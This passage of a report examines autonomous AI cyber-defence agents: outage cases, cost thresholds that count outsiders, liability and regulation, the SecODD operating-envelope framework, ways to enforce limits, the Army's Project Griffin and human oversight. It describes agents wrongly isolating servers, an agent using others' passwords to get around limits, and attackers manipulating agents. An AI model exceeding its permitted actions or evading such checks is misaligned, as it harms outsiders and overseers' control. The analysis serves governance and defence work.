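No-IP's *Details on Microsoft Takeover* (2014) reports that nearly five million hostnames stopped working and 1.8 million customer websites and devices became unreachable. Microsoft had claimed that more than 18,000 hostnames were malicious, but No-IP told Krebs on Security (2014) that it could find only a little over 2,000 of them still active. As the injured party, No-IP had reason to stress the damage. But even with Microsoft's higher count of malicious hostnames, well over 200 hostnames went offline for each malicious one.

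Microsoft later attributed the outages to a technical error, according to the joint statement in No-IP's *Vitalwerks and Microsoft Reach Settlement*. On 9 July, Microsoft also announced that it accepted Vitalwerks had not knowingly taken part in spreading the malware. The filtering was automatic, but people at Microsoft chose the target and a judge approved the seizure.

Ten years later, a routine update caused a much larger failure. The security company CrowdStrike frequently sends its customers' computers files that describe new kinds of suspicious behaviour. On 19 July 2024 it released one that made Windows crash. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) reports that the company withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update had by then affected about 8.5 million devices. This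 was under 1% of all Windows machines, but many of the affected machines ran critical services.

The new file instructed the software on each computer to read a 21st piece of input, but the software supplied only 20, and trying to read the missing one crashed the system. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that an automatic checker passed the file because it was also set up for 21 inputs. Four earlier releases of the same type had worked because none of them used the 21st input. Engineers wrote the file, and automatic systems checked and delivered it. CrowdStrike describes this type of file as separate from the AI in its product.

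The insurance and monitoring firm Parametrix (2024) estimates that the CrowdStrike outage cost America's 500 largest companies, excluding Microsoft, $5.4 billion in direct losses. Affected airlines lost an average of $143 million each, compared with $6 million for manufacturers. These companies were outside CrowdStrike, though many had a contract with it. The estimate does not include losses to the airlines' stranded passengers, who were a further step removed.

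Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for a large share of the world's websites, had an outage on 5 December 2025 while trying to protect customers from a newly disclosed flaw in widely used web software. Its engineers began to increase the amount of each web request that their filter could inspect. An internal testing tool could not handle the larger size, so they turned it off. That second change reached every server within seconds and triggered a bug that had gone unnoticed for years.

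Websites that accounted for 28% of the web traffic Cloudflare handles returned errors for about 25 minutes, according to Cloudflare (2025). People had decided on both changes, and automation spread the harmful one. A different change had caused a longer outage on 18 November. Cloudflare had promised its customers safeguards against such updates but had not finished installing them. Its 19 December plan, "Code Orange: Fail Small", gave that work priority over everything else.

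None of the four cases involved an autonomous AI defender, so none was false containment by one. *SecODD* (2026), a paper on setting operating limits for defence agents, makes the same distinction, using the CrowdStrike outage only to show that security tools can stop services. The cases are a poor guide to how often an agent would harm outsiders, since they are famous because they went wrong. They do show how large the harm can be when one security measure reaches many organisations at once. In three of them, people made the main decision shortly before the harm, so human approval did not prevent it.

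### Adding outsiders to the calculation

In the earlier file-server example, isolation cost the firm $20,000 (*D*) and prevented 90% (*e*) of a $2 million loss (*L*), so it was cheaper than doing nothing when the chance that the alert was real (*p*) exceeded about 1.1%.

Now suppose that forty independent pharmacies order medicine through that server, and that each loses $10,000 when it goes offline. Isolation then has an external cost of $400,000. Call this *X*. As with the firm's own disruption cost *D*, the pharmacies suffer it whether or not the alert is real. The threshold becomes

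*p* > (*D* + *X*) / (*eL*) = $420,000 / $1,800,000

which is about 23%, roughly twenty times higher than before.

An alert with a 30% chance of being real still passes that test. But if a person reviews it first, the pharmacies lose service only if the alert turns out to be real.

| Choice at *p* = 0.3 | Cost to the firm | Cost to the pharmacies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | $80,000 | $400,000 | $480,000 |
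| Review first | $306,100 | $120,000 | $426,100 |
| Do nothing | $600,000 | $0 | $600,000 |

Acting at once instead of waiting for review saves the firm $226,100 but costs the pharmacies an extra $280,000, so review is better overall. If the firm counted only its own costs, it would let the agent act without review whenever an alert had more than a 2.4% chance of being real. Including the pharmacies' costs raises that threshold to about 34%. A firm that ignores those costs would therefore automate its response to alerts between the two thresholds, which a person should review.

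This calculation still leaves out what outsiders lose in a successful attack. The intruder might steal the pharmacies' customer records, for example. If *B* is that loss, and isolation prevents the same share of it, the threshold for acting instead of doing nothing is

*p* > (*D* + *X*) / (*e*(*L* + *B*))

With *B* at $2 million, it falls from 23% to about 12%. At *p* = 0.3, acting at once becomes the cheapest choice again once *B* exceeds about $450,000. A firm that ignores outsiders therefore automates too much if they are hurt mainly by its mistakes, and may automate too little if they would suffer badly in an attack. The firm needs to estimate both *B* and *X*, and will usually find *X* easier because it can see who complains during an ordinary outage.

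### Ways to make the deployer count these costs

The firm can't count the pharmacies' losses until it knows that they use the server. **Dependency mapping** means listing the people and systems that rely on each machine, including those outside the firm. The agent could use the list to identify which servers need a review before isolation. But a firm can see only who connects to its server, not what they do with the data. A pharmacy might pass its stock list to a hospital the firm has never heard of. The CrowdStrike outage showed that counting machines is no substitute for such a list.

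Consultation can fill some of the gaps, because the pharmacies know how an outage would harm them. According to No-IP's spokeswoman, Microsoft first raised its concerns with the company at seven in the morning on the day of the takeover, when someone knocked on the chief executive's door. If Microsoft had spoken to No-IP earlier, it might have learned how many queries the filter would have to handle.

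But advance notice can also reach the attacker, and a firm has no time to call forty pharmacies while ransomware is spreading. It can avoid both problems by consulting people about the agent's rules before the agent goes live. The pharmacies might say, for instance, that an outage at three in the morning does them almost no harm. They might also exaggerate their losses, since they don't bear the damage from attacks that a more cautious agent lets through.

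A contract gives the pharmacies a reason to estimate their losses more carefully. The firm could promise to pay each pharmacy a fixed sum for every hour that the firm's server is isolated by mistake, and charge more for a higher sum. The external cost would then appear in the firm's own accounts. However, contracts often cap such payments far below the real loss. They also protect only the people who sign them, which leaves out patients who can't get medicine while the server is offline.

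**Liability**, the legal duty to compensate people for harm, can cover people who have no contract with the organisation. It is difficult to apply to an agent's mistake because several organisations may have contributed to it. In a scenario in *SecODD*, an agent sees a program renaming many files, takes it for ransomware and isolates an important server. The program was carrying out an approved data migration. *SecODD* traces the mistake to the deployer, which had not told the agent about the planned work, and also to the agent's supplier and the infrastructure provider that delivers the logs.

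Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani (2026) point out in *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence* that law and regulation are mostly based on the assumption that a person looked at an incident, weighed the options and authorised the response. With an agent, people made the relevant choices months earlier, when they designed and configured it. Someone may still be liable, since courts already deal with defective products that nobody was operating at the time. But a claim becomes slower and more expensive, and a pharmacy that has lost $10,000 may not bring one. Giving someone the job of managing a risk does not settle who is liable either, because responsibility for managing a risk and legal liability for it are linked but not identical, as *Managing Inherent Risk* (2026) notes in the context of military systems.

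Liability can also make a firm too reluctant to act. If a court made the firm pay for every mistaken isolation but never for an attack that spread because the agent did not act, the firm would count *X* and ignore *B*. In the example with stolen records, it would set its threshold for acting at 23%, when 12% would be better for everyone together.

Insurance could turn an uncertain liability into a yearly premium. An insurer might charge less if the firm requires a review before isolating shared servers. But much of the loss from a large outage may be uninsured. Parametrix expected cyber insurance to cover no more than 10% to 20% of the $5.4 billion, because companies' policies had high deductibles and low limits. Gorelick (2024) reports that the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter and the analysts at CyberCube also expected most losses to be uninsured. According to CIO Dive, CyberCube estimated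 insured losses of between $400 million and $1.5 billion, which might still have been the worst cyber insurance loss in twenty years.

Those policies mostly paid companies for their own losses. An insurer will charge a deployer for harm to outsiders only if the deployer is liable for it, so insurance can't replace liability law. Insurers also have few past claims to help them price cover for defence agents. If one faulty model runs at a thousand firms, the insurer may have to pay them all on the same day.

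**Regulation** doesn't depend on anybody suing. A regulator could require firms in certain industries to map their dependencies, or to get human approval before an agent cuts off a service that hospitals use. Yazdinejad and colleagues propose that rules for defence agents should limit the agents' autonomy, state when a person must step in, make every action auditable and set up coordination across borders. They find that the existing G7, OECD and United Nations frameworks mostly offer principles in these areas and few limits that an engineer could build into a system.

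Their main example is an electricity grid, where an agent may need to isolate part of a substation's network within milliseconds. A rule that always required human approval could cause the blackout it was meant to prevent. They also acknowledge that fully autonomous defence agents are still largely conceptual or at an early stage, so detailed rules written now could be out of date before many firms have such agents. Grid operators currently tend to let automated defences act on the computer network but require human authorisation for changes to physical switches. A regulator could reasonably begin by making that practice compulsory.

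A regulator also can't know the values of *D*, *X* and *L* for every server in the country. A single threshold would be too strict for some firms and too lax for others. Requiring firms to estimate external costs and show their working is more flexible, but a firm that wants to act freely will be tempted to estimate low.

### When the harm crosses a border

The forty pharmacies could be in another country. If the firm's agent isolates a server on the firm's own premises, it has not entered anyone else's network, so it would be hard to argue that the outage violates the other country's sovereignty. Sovereignty becomes a serious question if an agent enters a foreign computer to delete malware, as Welchia did, and a government is responsible for the agent.

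Lawyers disagree about what sovereignty forbids in such a case. Some treat it as a rule that a state can break merely by intruding on another state's systems. Others, including Britain's attorney general in a 2018 speech, treat it as a background principle and rely on narrower rules, such as the ban on intervening in another state's affairs. The American law professor Peter Margulies describes the dispute without taking a side in *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities Below and Above the Use of Force Threshold* (2020), which is mainly about how strongly a state may respond once it has been wronged.

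All these rules bind states, but private companies will run most defence agents on infrastructure such as power grids. The principle of due diligence partly fills this gap. Under this principle, a state should not knowingly allow people to use its territory to harm other states, so a government might have to intervene if it learned that a company's agent kept cutting off hospitals abroad. Governments dispute whether this duty is binding in cyberspace.

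Yazdinejad and colleagues argue that due diligence, like sovereignty and attribution, depends on identifiable human intent, which an agent's action may lack. This seems too strong for due diligence, which concerns what the government knew and what it could reasonably have done. Neither depends on whether a person or a program cut off the hospital.

When a state itself responds to an attack, proportionality limits what it may do. Margulies distinguishes three situations. A state acting in self-defence must do no more than it needs to stop the attack. In an armed conflict, the expected harm to civilians must not be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. A state may also respond to another state's breach of the law with countermeasures, which would otherwise be unlawful and should aim to persuade the other state to comply.

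He argues that states need autonomous agents because seconds can decide how much damage a cyberattack does. If the law judges the victim's response too strictly, it rewards whoever attacks first. He would therefore give the victim a "margin of appreciation", meaning some deference about what counts as proportionate in self-defence and countermeasures. Because such agents can be brittle, biased and hard to explain, he would grant this deference only to states that have taken all feasible precautions.

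Margulies proposes that a state take precautions by mapping the adversary's network in advance, monitoring the agent with other systems, helping to repair damage afterwards and reviewing the agent's performance regularly. An attack may leave no time for these precautions, so a state could take some before the attack and some after its response. A state whose response damaged a third country's network would have to provide a patch if it could. Margulies acknowledges that part of this is a proposal for what the law should become. The duty to take precautions is explicit in the law of armed conflict, but he has to argue that it also exists in the other two situations.

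His case for speed is strong when the attack is fast and the response stays inside the victim's own network, but such a response rarely needs the deference he proposes. Deference matters most when the agent acts on other people's systems, because the victim knows least about who depends on those. Mapping those systems beforehand could help, but it may mean breaking into them. The third country's pharmacies would also have to rely on a promise of repairs from a state that may be at war.

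International lawyers have only recently begun to work on these problems. Liivoja and Väljataga (2021) write in *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities under International Law* that lawyers had long discussed cyber operations and autonomous military systems separately. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a leading guide to international law in cyberspace, recognises that software can act autonomously but does not examine the implications. A firm with customers abroad will get clearer answers from its contracts and from the laws of the countries where those customers live.

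## Setting limits on what the agent may do

The wholesaler can now estimate which response actions are worth automating and whom they might hurt. It has to turn those estimates into limits that software can check each action against after the agent chooses it and before it is carried out.

One method for writing an envelope comes from *SecODD*, by Jina Kang and Jeong-Han Yun of South Korea's National Security Research Institute and Hyesong Choi of Soongsil University. They borrow the idea from self-driving cars, which may drive themselves only within an "operational design domain", for example on dry motorways in daylight. A defence agent's domain specifies servers and maintenance windows instead of roads and weather.

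### Writing the envelope

*SecODD* defines the envelope as

*Envelope* ⊆ *A* × *T* × *D* × *P*

*A* is the list of asset types, *T* the time windows, *D* the levels of data sensitivity and *P* the possible responses. The right-hand side contains every combination of one item from each list. The envelope is the set of combinations that the firm has chosen to allow, and all others are forbidden. Six asset types, four time windows, three levels of data sensitivity and seven responses give 504 combinations.

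Permission has to apply to combinations because the same action can be harmless on Tuesday afternoon and ruinous during the overnight stock count. If the firm wrote four separate lists, and they included the stock database, the night shift and isolation, the agent could isolate the database in the middle of the count. Part of the wholesaler's envelope might look like this:

| Assets | Times | Data | Response | Who decides |
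|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test servers | Any | No customer data | Isolate | Agent |
| Web servers | No scheduled work | Orders | Isolate, if another web server is answering customers | Agent |
| Stock database | No scheduled work | Stock and prices | Isolate | Agent |
| Stock database | Overnight count or other scheduled work | Stock and prices | Isolate | On-call engineer |
| Identity servers | Any | Passwords | Isolate | On-call engineer |
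| All employee accounts | Any | Any | Revoke together | Two senior managers |

The example envelope in *SecODD* is more cautious. The agent may isolate machines that are not in production, but needs approval from two people to act on customer-facing services. If its information about planned changes is missing or out of date, it may only make suggestions. This is a sensible default, but at a firm with an unreliable change calendar, the agent will often be limited to suggestions.

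Kang, Yun and Choi also let permission depend on circumstances. For example, the agent might temporarily be allowed to isolate a production server that is normally off limits if there are strong signs of ransomware and a recent check found that nobody had tampered with the software. Their formal definition applies such conditions only to combinations already in the envelope, but this example adds a new one. The firm should decide whether to allow such additions. If it does, an attacker may be able to take production servers offline by faking an emergency.

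### Four control states and the chance to intervene

The envelope determines what the agent may do, and its control state determines how much it may do alone. *SecODD* has four states:

- **Advisory:** The agent proposes an action and a person decides.
- **Reversible:** The agent acts alone, but only where rollback is possible within a set time, such as a few minutes for a quarantined machine.
- **High-impact:** The agent takes serious actions that people have authorised in advance, and a person must review each one afterwards.
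- **Halted:** The agent stops and keeps only minimal powers.

Alarms, human overrides and failed checks on software updates can move the agent from one state to another. For example, the wholesaler might halt the agent if an update doesn't carry a valid signature from the vendor.

The framework also measures whether human control is realistic, using *P*<sub>int</sub>, the probability that a qualified person can override the agent within a time limit, given the agent's control state and the time of day. The firm estimates this probability from response logs, tests of the override channels and records of who was on call.

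Suppose the wholesaler gives its engineers five minutes to stop the agent and tests them in drills. They stop it in time in 48 of 50 daytime drills (96%) but only 14 of 20 night drills (70%). In the paper's audit, human oversight passes only if the 95th percentile of override times is within the limit, so at least 95% of overrides must arrive in time. The wholesaler passes only during the day, so it might allow high-impact actions only then.

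The firm has to count the drills in which nobody responded. If the engineers slept through six night calls, the average override time would cover only the other 14 drills and would look excellent. Even a high score doesn't guarantee that people can prevent harm. If the agent can close the online shop in one second, a five-minute override still leaves customers without it for up to five minutes. The score also doesn't measure whether the engineer understood the situation well enough to make the right choice.

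### Evidence of due care

Under *SecODD*, a firm's obligations grow with the agent's autonomy. An advisory agent needs only ordinary AI governance. An agent that takes reversible actions needs a risk assessment, an override, logs, rollback and controlled updates. High-impact actions also require formal authorisation, independent validation, the means to pay for damage and seven kinds of evidence, which the paper calls a "Mitigation Safe Harbor".

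| Condition | What the wholesaler would need to show |
|---|---|
| Declared envelope | Each version of the envelope and the list of forbidden actions |
| Human review | Advance authorisation for high-impact actions, and review within the time limit |
| Independent evaluation | Results from simulated attacks and shadow mode, within the declared envelope |
| Tamper-evident logs | Inputs, model and policy versions, scores, commands and overrides |
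| Sound updates | Installation of safety-critical updates by the vendor's deadline |
| Working override | Regular rehearsals of rollback and of more than one override channel |
| Incident reports | Reports to a registry after 24 hours, 72 hours and 30 days |

This safe harbour only organises the evidence that a firm took care, and doesn't protect the firm from legal liability as safe harbours usually do. The framework also lists each organisation's role, authority, duties and evidence. The agent's vendor, for instance, has the authority to withdraw a faulty playbook, a duty to disclose the agent's known limits, and test reports to prove that it did so. After an incident, investigators check which safeguard failed and who could have prevented or detected the failure.

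A score summarises how far the deploying firm is accountable for an action:

*L* = α × (1 if the action was outside the envelope) + β × (1 − *P*<sub>int</sub>) + γ × (1 if a safe-harbour condition failed)

The weights α, β and γ are policy choices. If all three are 1, an action outside the envelope with no failed conditions at the wholesaler scores 1.04 during the day and 1.30 at night. Kang, Yun and Choi intend the score to guide an investigation, and don't use it to calculate damages.

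A firm could avoid the first term by declaring an envelope so wide that nothing falls outside it. Requiring independent evaluation provides some protection, because a wider envelope should require more testing. But the framework doesn't specify how much testing each combination needs, so the authorising official should ask for results from the riskiest combinations.

### A file migration that looks like ransomware

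In the paper's main scenario, an agent mistakes an approved migration for ransomware. It isolates the server, ends the open sessions and freezes a service principal, an account that software uses to reach other systems. A customer-facing service goes down.

*SecODD* analyses the incident in five steps: the control state, the envelope, each organisation's evidence, the safe-harbour conditions and the remedy. The agent was in the reversible state, but its declared envelope did not include the migration window, so its action fails the envelope check. It passes the other three audit checks, which cover the logs, the override and the rollback. An agent can pass those three and still cause an outage, because they mostly help people to limit and explain a mistake.

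The paper proposes three remedies. The agent should drop to the advisory state when it lacks information about planned changes. It should require two independent signs of ransomware before containing anything. It should lose the power to act alone after repeated false positives on the same type of important asset.

The agent can't follow the first rule unless it can tell an empty calendar from a broken one, so the calendar should send a regular signal even when no work is planned. The second rule adds little if a migration would produce both signs, as it would with mass renaming and a surge in disk activity. The third takes effect only after customers have lost service more than once.

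The scenario also contains a classification error. The paper's definitions give freezing a service principal on a critical system as an example of a high-impact action, but the scenario puts the agent in the reversible category. If the agent belonged in the high-impact category, this action would have needed approval from two people, and the pass for human oversight would be doubtful. A firm should classify a sequence of actions by its most serious step.

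In a second scenario, the limits on the agent are too loose. Maintenance leaves a clock wrong, so employees' one-time login codes stop working. The agent mistakes the failed logins for an attack and revokes credentials across the organisation before anyone can intervene. Kang, Yun and Choi would remove this power and let the agent use milder measures, such as slowing login attempts or asking for more proof of identity.

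This evaluation uses scenarios rather than measurements from a working operations centre, so the passes and failures follow from the paper's assumptions. The paper acknowledges that real deployments would have to supply the data for setting thresholds and weights. The framework gives a firm a useful format for its limits, but there is no evidence yet that firms using it have fewer outages.

### Five ways to enforce the limits

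Withholding a credential is probably the firmest way to enforce a limit. If the agent's account has no power over the identity server, a deceived agent can't use that account to isolate the server. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, notes that restrictions on what an agent can reach work regardless of its internal logic. The main gap is that credentials usually permit a type of action on a particular machine whatever the circumstances, so an account that can isolate each of four web servers can isolate all four at once. The agent may also find and use someone else's password to get around the limit.

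**A list of allowed actions** can be more precise. The network controller checks the list before it obeys a command. Chhabra and colleagues describe AgentSpec, which provides a small language for writing such limits on tools and data. Another system, Progent, applies its policies whenever an agent calls a tool. *A2AS* (2025), which promotes its own framework, objects that Progent covers only these calls. The objection is fair, because an agent could tell an engineer that a healthy server is infected, and the engineer might isolate the server without the agent calling a tool.

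Checking commands one at a time can also miss their combined effect. If the agent may revoke a single employee's credentials, it can lock out all 600 employees with 600 permitted commands. Some newer tools check whole sequences of actions, according to *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026). The wholesaler could start with a simple cap on how many employees' credentials the agent may revoke in an hour.

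**Explicit rules** can block an action based on the state of the network, such as "Never disconnect the last working web server." *SoK* recommends enforcing such rules in a separate service, so that they still work if an attacker takes over the agent's planning. A rule can also reverse an action the agent has taken, but customers may have lost service by then.

Nobody can write a rule for every case, because just twenty yes-or-no facts about a network produce more than a million possible situations. A broader rule, such as "keep at least one server running for every service", covers many of them at once, including some its writers never considered. But it will sometimes be wrong. For example, if the last web server is sending malware to customers, the firm may want it offline immediately.

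**Penalties in training** don't require anyone to list every situation. But a penalty only discourages an action, and a well-trained agent will still take that action once an attack looks likely enough, as in the earlier example with the one-in-eleven threshold. If the agent loses 500 points for leaving an intruder on the last web server, designers who wanted to forbid isolating that server would need to set the penalty for isolating it to at least 500 points.

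Even then, the agent might behave differently in situations the simulation did not include. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) finds that autonomous incident response has no formal safety guarantees when conditions change or an attacker manipulates the agent. Designers could also train the agent to imitate examples of acceptable responses, while a second network learns to tell the agent's responses from the examples. This would require many good examples, and few defence agents have operated long enough to provide them.

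**A separate checking agent** can consider context that a fixed rule leaves out. GuardAgent, for example, turns safety requirements into code that checks another agent's actions, without retraining that agent. *A2AS* notes that people must still write the policies by hand and that the method depends on an additional reasoning model. The checker may therefore miss problems the policy doesn't cover and make its own mistakes.

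Suppose the wholesaler's agent would wrongly isolate 20 healthy servers a year. A checker that catches 90% of these mistakes leaves two. But if both agents mistake the overnight stock count for an attack, the checker could miss most of the 20. The checker may also reject good decisions. If it blocks one correct isolation in twenty, the intruder in that case stays connected until a person steps in.

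Checks that use the same model may be more likely to share mistakes. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) uses one language model to compare both an agent's inputs and its replies to users with lists of allowed and forbidden behaviour. Using one model is simpler, but text that gets past the first check might also get past the second. Checking replies to users is also easier than judging whether a hospital or a warehouse needs a particular server.

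The wholesaler can combine these methods. It should enforce its most important limits through credentials and rules outside the agent, and train the agent to run into those limits less often. A checking agent is better suited to actions that the rules permit but that look odd in the circumstances.

Rejected commands can also reveal unusual behaviour. *SoK* suggests automatically reducing an agent's autonomy when its behaviour becomes unusual, for instance if it suddenly attempts many destructive actions. The wholesaler might move its agent to the advisory state after three rejected commands in an hour. The third rejection should also trigger a call to an engineer, as reaching the hourly limit on isolations does, in case an attacker provoked the commands.

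### What the US Army asked for in Project Griffin

The Army's Project Griffin shows which limits one large buyer wants. The project grew out of an exercise in which technology companies considered how the Army could respond to thousands of simultaneous autonomous attacks. The U.S. Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* lists old systems and uneven modernisation among the problems they discussed. These problems also make limits on an agent harder to enforce, because an old machine may have no software that can check or reverse the agent's commands.

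In August 2026 the Army issued a call for a system named the Intelligent Response and Orchestration Node (IRON). According to the text of the call in Intelligence Community News' *Army seeks Project Griffin*, IRON must analyse security alerts in near real time, distinguish real threats from false positives, and carry out actions such as isolating machines or blocking traffic. It must also keep a complete audit trail by creating and updating a service ticket for every action.

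The system may act when malicious behaviour "or anomalous conditions" meet specified thresholds. Letting it act on anomalous conditions is risky because a legitimate file migration is also anomalous. None of the four abilities covers planned work or data sensitivity, so the Army would need to add limits for both when it configures the system.

The solicitation also asked for human controls, according to DefenseScoop's *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won’t run up token costs*. Administrators must be able to set, adjust and audit the confidence thresholds for different levels of response. A "master kill switch" must stop pending actions at the higher levels within seconds, and an "undo" function must reverse commands the agents have triggered. IRON's commands cover seven functions, from temporary firewall blocks to patching.

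A kill switch for pending actions helps only if there is a delay between the decision and the action. If IRON isolates a machine in a fraction of a second, a person cannot reach the switch in time. The Army could briefly delay high-impact actions, but that would give a fast attacker more time. The Army would depend on the undo function to reverse actions already taken.

IRON is to act through policy enforcement points, which are existing tools such as Microsoft Defender that apply decisions on individual machines. The five countries' guidance and NSA's *Automation and Orchestration Pillar* both include a central policy decision point to check requests, but the Army's call gives IRON itself the "core decision-making" role. If the enforcement points carry out every command from IRON, they will carry out its mistakes. To prevent this, a separate component would have to check IRON's commands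 and be able to block them.

On 26 October, the Army announced that it had selected Amazon Web Services and World Wide Technology for a pilot worth a combined $2.6 million, according to MeriTalk's *Army Launches Project Gatekeeper to Speed Commercial Software Cyber Reviews*. The Army had received more than 100 submissions. In a post quoted by DefenseScoop's *Army taps AWS and WWT to boost AI-enabled cybersecurity initiative* (2026), an executive wrote that World Wide Technology is working with another company, Crogl, to connect agents to the tools that cyber teams use.

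Despite the awards, the Army still limits what agents may do on their own. Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber advisor, said in August that the goal was to respond alongside a human operator "or perhaps in the future even autonomously", according to AFCEA's *The Army Seeks Solutions To Respond Agentically to Cyber Threats*. He acknowledged that policy and legal questions remained. MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* reports that Lt. Gen. Christopher Eubank, who leads the command, said in October that a human was still in the loop for everything its existing agents did.

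Eubank's command, which will run IRON, treats its agents like new human operators. It starts with narrow limits based on what people have learned from running networks, and relaxes them as the agents improve, according to DefenseScoop's *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026). Human experience is a reasonable source for the first limits, but an agent may make mistakes that no operator has made. The command could relax one limit at a time, such as the permitted hours or types of machine. If false containments then increased, it would know which permission to withdraw.

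## Placing human oversight at each stage

The wholesaler now has limits on its agent, but people still have to choose those limits, watch how the agent behaves within them and change them after a mistake. Most of these decisions come long before an attack. If a firm's only oversight is an approval button, people have to decide during the attack, when they have the least time to think.

### Decisions before the agent goes live

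During design, people decide what the agent should protect, which response actions it can take and how heavily to penalise each kind of mistake. They need to know what each server does for the business, and the security team may not know this. Suppose the designers ask the head of sales to approve the penalties from the earlier example, which produced a threshold of one in eleven. The approval means little unless someone explains that the agent will cut off a sales server that has a 90% chance of being healthy.

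During training, people decide which examples the agent learns from and what the right answer is in each. Ligo and colleagues see this as a major opportunity to shape the agent, because many detection systems learn from events people have labelled as attacks or as harmless. They also warn that representative examples are scarce and expensive, and that labelling cannot cover events unlike any seen before.

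The person labelling an event needs to know its full context, including whether the IT department planned it. Labelling becomes a formality when a firm reuses its closed tickets, the records that analysts file after investigating an alert. If the analysts pasted the agent's own verdicts into those tickets, the next version of the agent will learn the old version's mistakes as though people had confirmed them.

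At authorisation, the official decides which actions the agent may take without asking. Shahriar and colleagues describe four levels of authority. At level 0 the agent only recommends actions, and at level 1 it assists a person. At level 2 it carries out parts of the work but needs approval at critical points, and at level 3 it works from start to finish with little or no human involvement. The levels describe the authority that people give an agent, not its model's ability, so the wholesaler could run the same model at level 3 on laptops and at level 0 on identity servers.

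To choose the levels, the official needs the agent's error rate for each type of action and evidence that the supervisors can do their job, such as results from the override drills that *SecODD* uses to measure intervention. Authorisation becomes a formality if the security plan lists "human oversight" as a control and nobody has checked whether the supervisors catch the agent's errors.

A legal duty to provide oversight may not make that oversight effective. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, argue that the oversight rules in the European Union's AI Act suit autonomous agents badly, because these systems are meant to run with little human involvement. A firm might comply on paper by naming a supervisor who has no realistic chance of stopping the agent. Most of the Act's duties also apply only to systems it classes as high-risk, and not every agent falls into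 that class. The EU has postponed those duties to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system.

### The case against interrupting an agent

Once the agent is live, a supervisor may approve, stop or reverse its actions. To do this well, the supervisor has to know what the agent has seen, what it is about to do, what depends on the affected machine and how to undo the action. Ligo and colleagues doubt that anyone can learn all this during a fast attack. They conclude that people should generally not interfere after the agent has begun a course of action.

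They first argue that human approval brings back delay. Even an alert, well-trained operator becomes a bottleneck when an attack strikes many places at once. A person who takes over halfway through may also misread the situation and ruin a defence that was working. For example, an engineer who sees six isolated servers and reconnects one may give the intruder a route back to the other five.

Overriding the agent is worthwhile only if the human alternative would do less damage, and during an attack there may be no time to find out. Ligo and colleagues admit that this leaves it unclear when a person should step in. They prefer that people exercise control beforehand, through the training data, the choice of algorithm and simulations of what the agent might do.

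Ligo and colleagues compare the supervisor with a standby driver in a self-driving car. Suppose a child runs into the road from between parked cars, and the car begins to swerve. A driver who grabs the wheel may spoil the manoeuvre or react more slowly than the car would have. As long as the car is unlikely to make a mistake, the driver should leave it alone. They think the case against interference is even stronger for cyber defence, because a trained driver can at least drive, but nobody can match a defence agent's speed or read as much data.

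The comparison works well for an attack that spreads in seconds, but it depends on the car rarely making a mistake. Developers can estimate the car's error rate from a very large number of ordinary journeys. The wholesaler has six months of shadow mode and one known error on its identity server, which is far too little evidence to justify the same trust.

The danger to the child also lasts only a moment, whereas an isolated server stays isolated until someone reconnects it. An engineer can therefore prevent most of the harm from a wrong isolation despite being far slower than the agent. If the agent wrongly isolates the wholesaler's identity server, an engineer who notices after fifteen minutes and reconnects it limits the loss to £10,000, instead of the £160,000 in the risk register.

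Under the current definitions of SAE International, the engineering body behind the industry's automation scale, a level 3 car relies on a driver in an emergency, but a level 4 car must be able to reach a safe stop by itself. Ligo and colleagues set their example in a car at level 3 or level 4 and assume that both levels rely on a driver. If people can't take over from a defence agent in time, its designers likewise need to give it a safe way to stop, as well as telling people not to intervene.

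Networks also differ from roads in that an attacker may study the agent and provoke it deliberately, as a child running into the road would not do to a car. A person who suspects this has a good reason to intervene. But attackers can fool people too. Someone could phone the on-call engineer, pretend to be a manager who can't log in, and ask for the isolated server to be reconnected. A firm that lets people override the agent therefore has to protect the override as well.

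### Slow attacks, permanent actions and missing context

How long a person can safely spend on an alert depends on how fast the intruder is doing damage at the time. One reply to Ligo and colleagues is that many attacks leave plenty of time. *CORTEX* (2025), a paper on using language-model agents to sort alerts, cites an IBM report that puts the time to identify and contain a breach at 241 days. Intrusions can therefore last for months, but the figure includes the period before anyone knew about them. A firm can't use it to set a safe review time, because an intruder may wait quietly for 200 days and then encrypt everything in an hour.

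Some of an agent's actions can't be undone. Wiping an infected server, for example, may destroy the only copy of the day's orders and the evidence of how the intruder got in. A firm can often split such a response in two. The agent isolates the server at once, which stops the attack from spreading, and a person then decides whether to wipe it. This avoids most of the conflict between speed and oversight, because only the reversible step is urgent. Splitting the response doesn't help when isolation is itself dangerous, as it might be for a refinery controller.

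The strongest reason to involve a person is that they may know something the agent doesn't. In the earlier file-server example, the threshold for isolating the server was about 1.1%, so an engineer should reconnect it only after the chance of a real attack has fallen below that. Learning that a colleague is moving files tonight might lower the chance that far immediately, but a feeling that the alert looks odd won't. Ligo and colleagues are therefore right to distrust interruptions made out of nervousness, but their argument has less force when the person has new information.

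A firm can supply many of those facts in advance by giving the agent the work schedule. But some are not written down, and others change during the attack. Kott allows for this in the design of the NATO agent, writing that safety may in exceptional cases require the agent to contact a remote human controller. Kott adds that the agent and a remote defence centre need a clear protocol for handing responsibility back and forth. If both work at the same time, they also need rules to keep their actions from conflicting. At the wholesaler, such a rule might stop the agent from re-isolating a server just after an engineer has reconnected it.

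### What happens when analysts check an agent's work

Whether supervision is worth the delay also depends on how well people supervise. The clearest recent evidence from security work comes from *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026). Two doctoral students worked for about fourteen months as analysts in a large university's security operations centre, the team that monitors the university's networks. They built a language-model agent, the Companion, which looked up each alert in the centre's tools and drafted a report with a verdict and a recommended action. It could read data but could not change anything.

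For the last four months, the students offered the Companion to other experienced analysts. Six of them used it on the 108 tickets in the study, and three of those analysts handled 100 of the tickets. The analysts tended to either keep a draft nearly whole or discard it. They filed the text word for word on 35 tickets and used none of it on ten. The median similarity between the draft and the final report was 96.7%.

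Analysts agreed with the Companion's judgement much less often than they reused its words:

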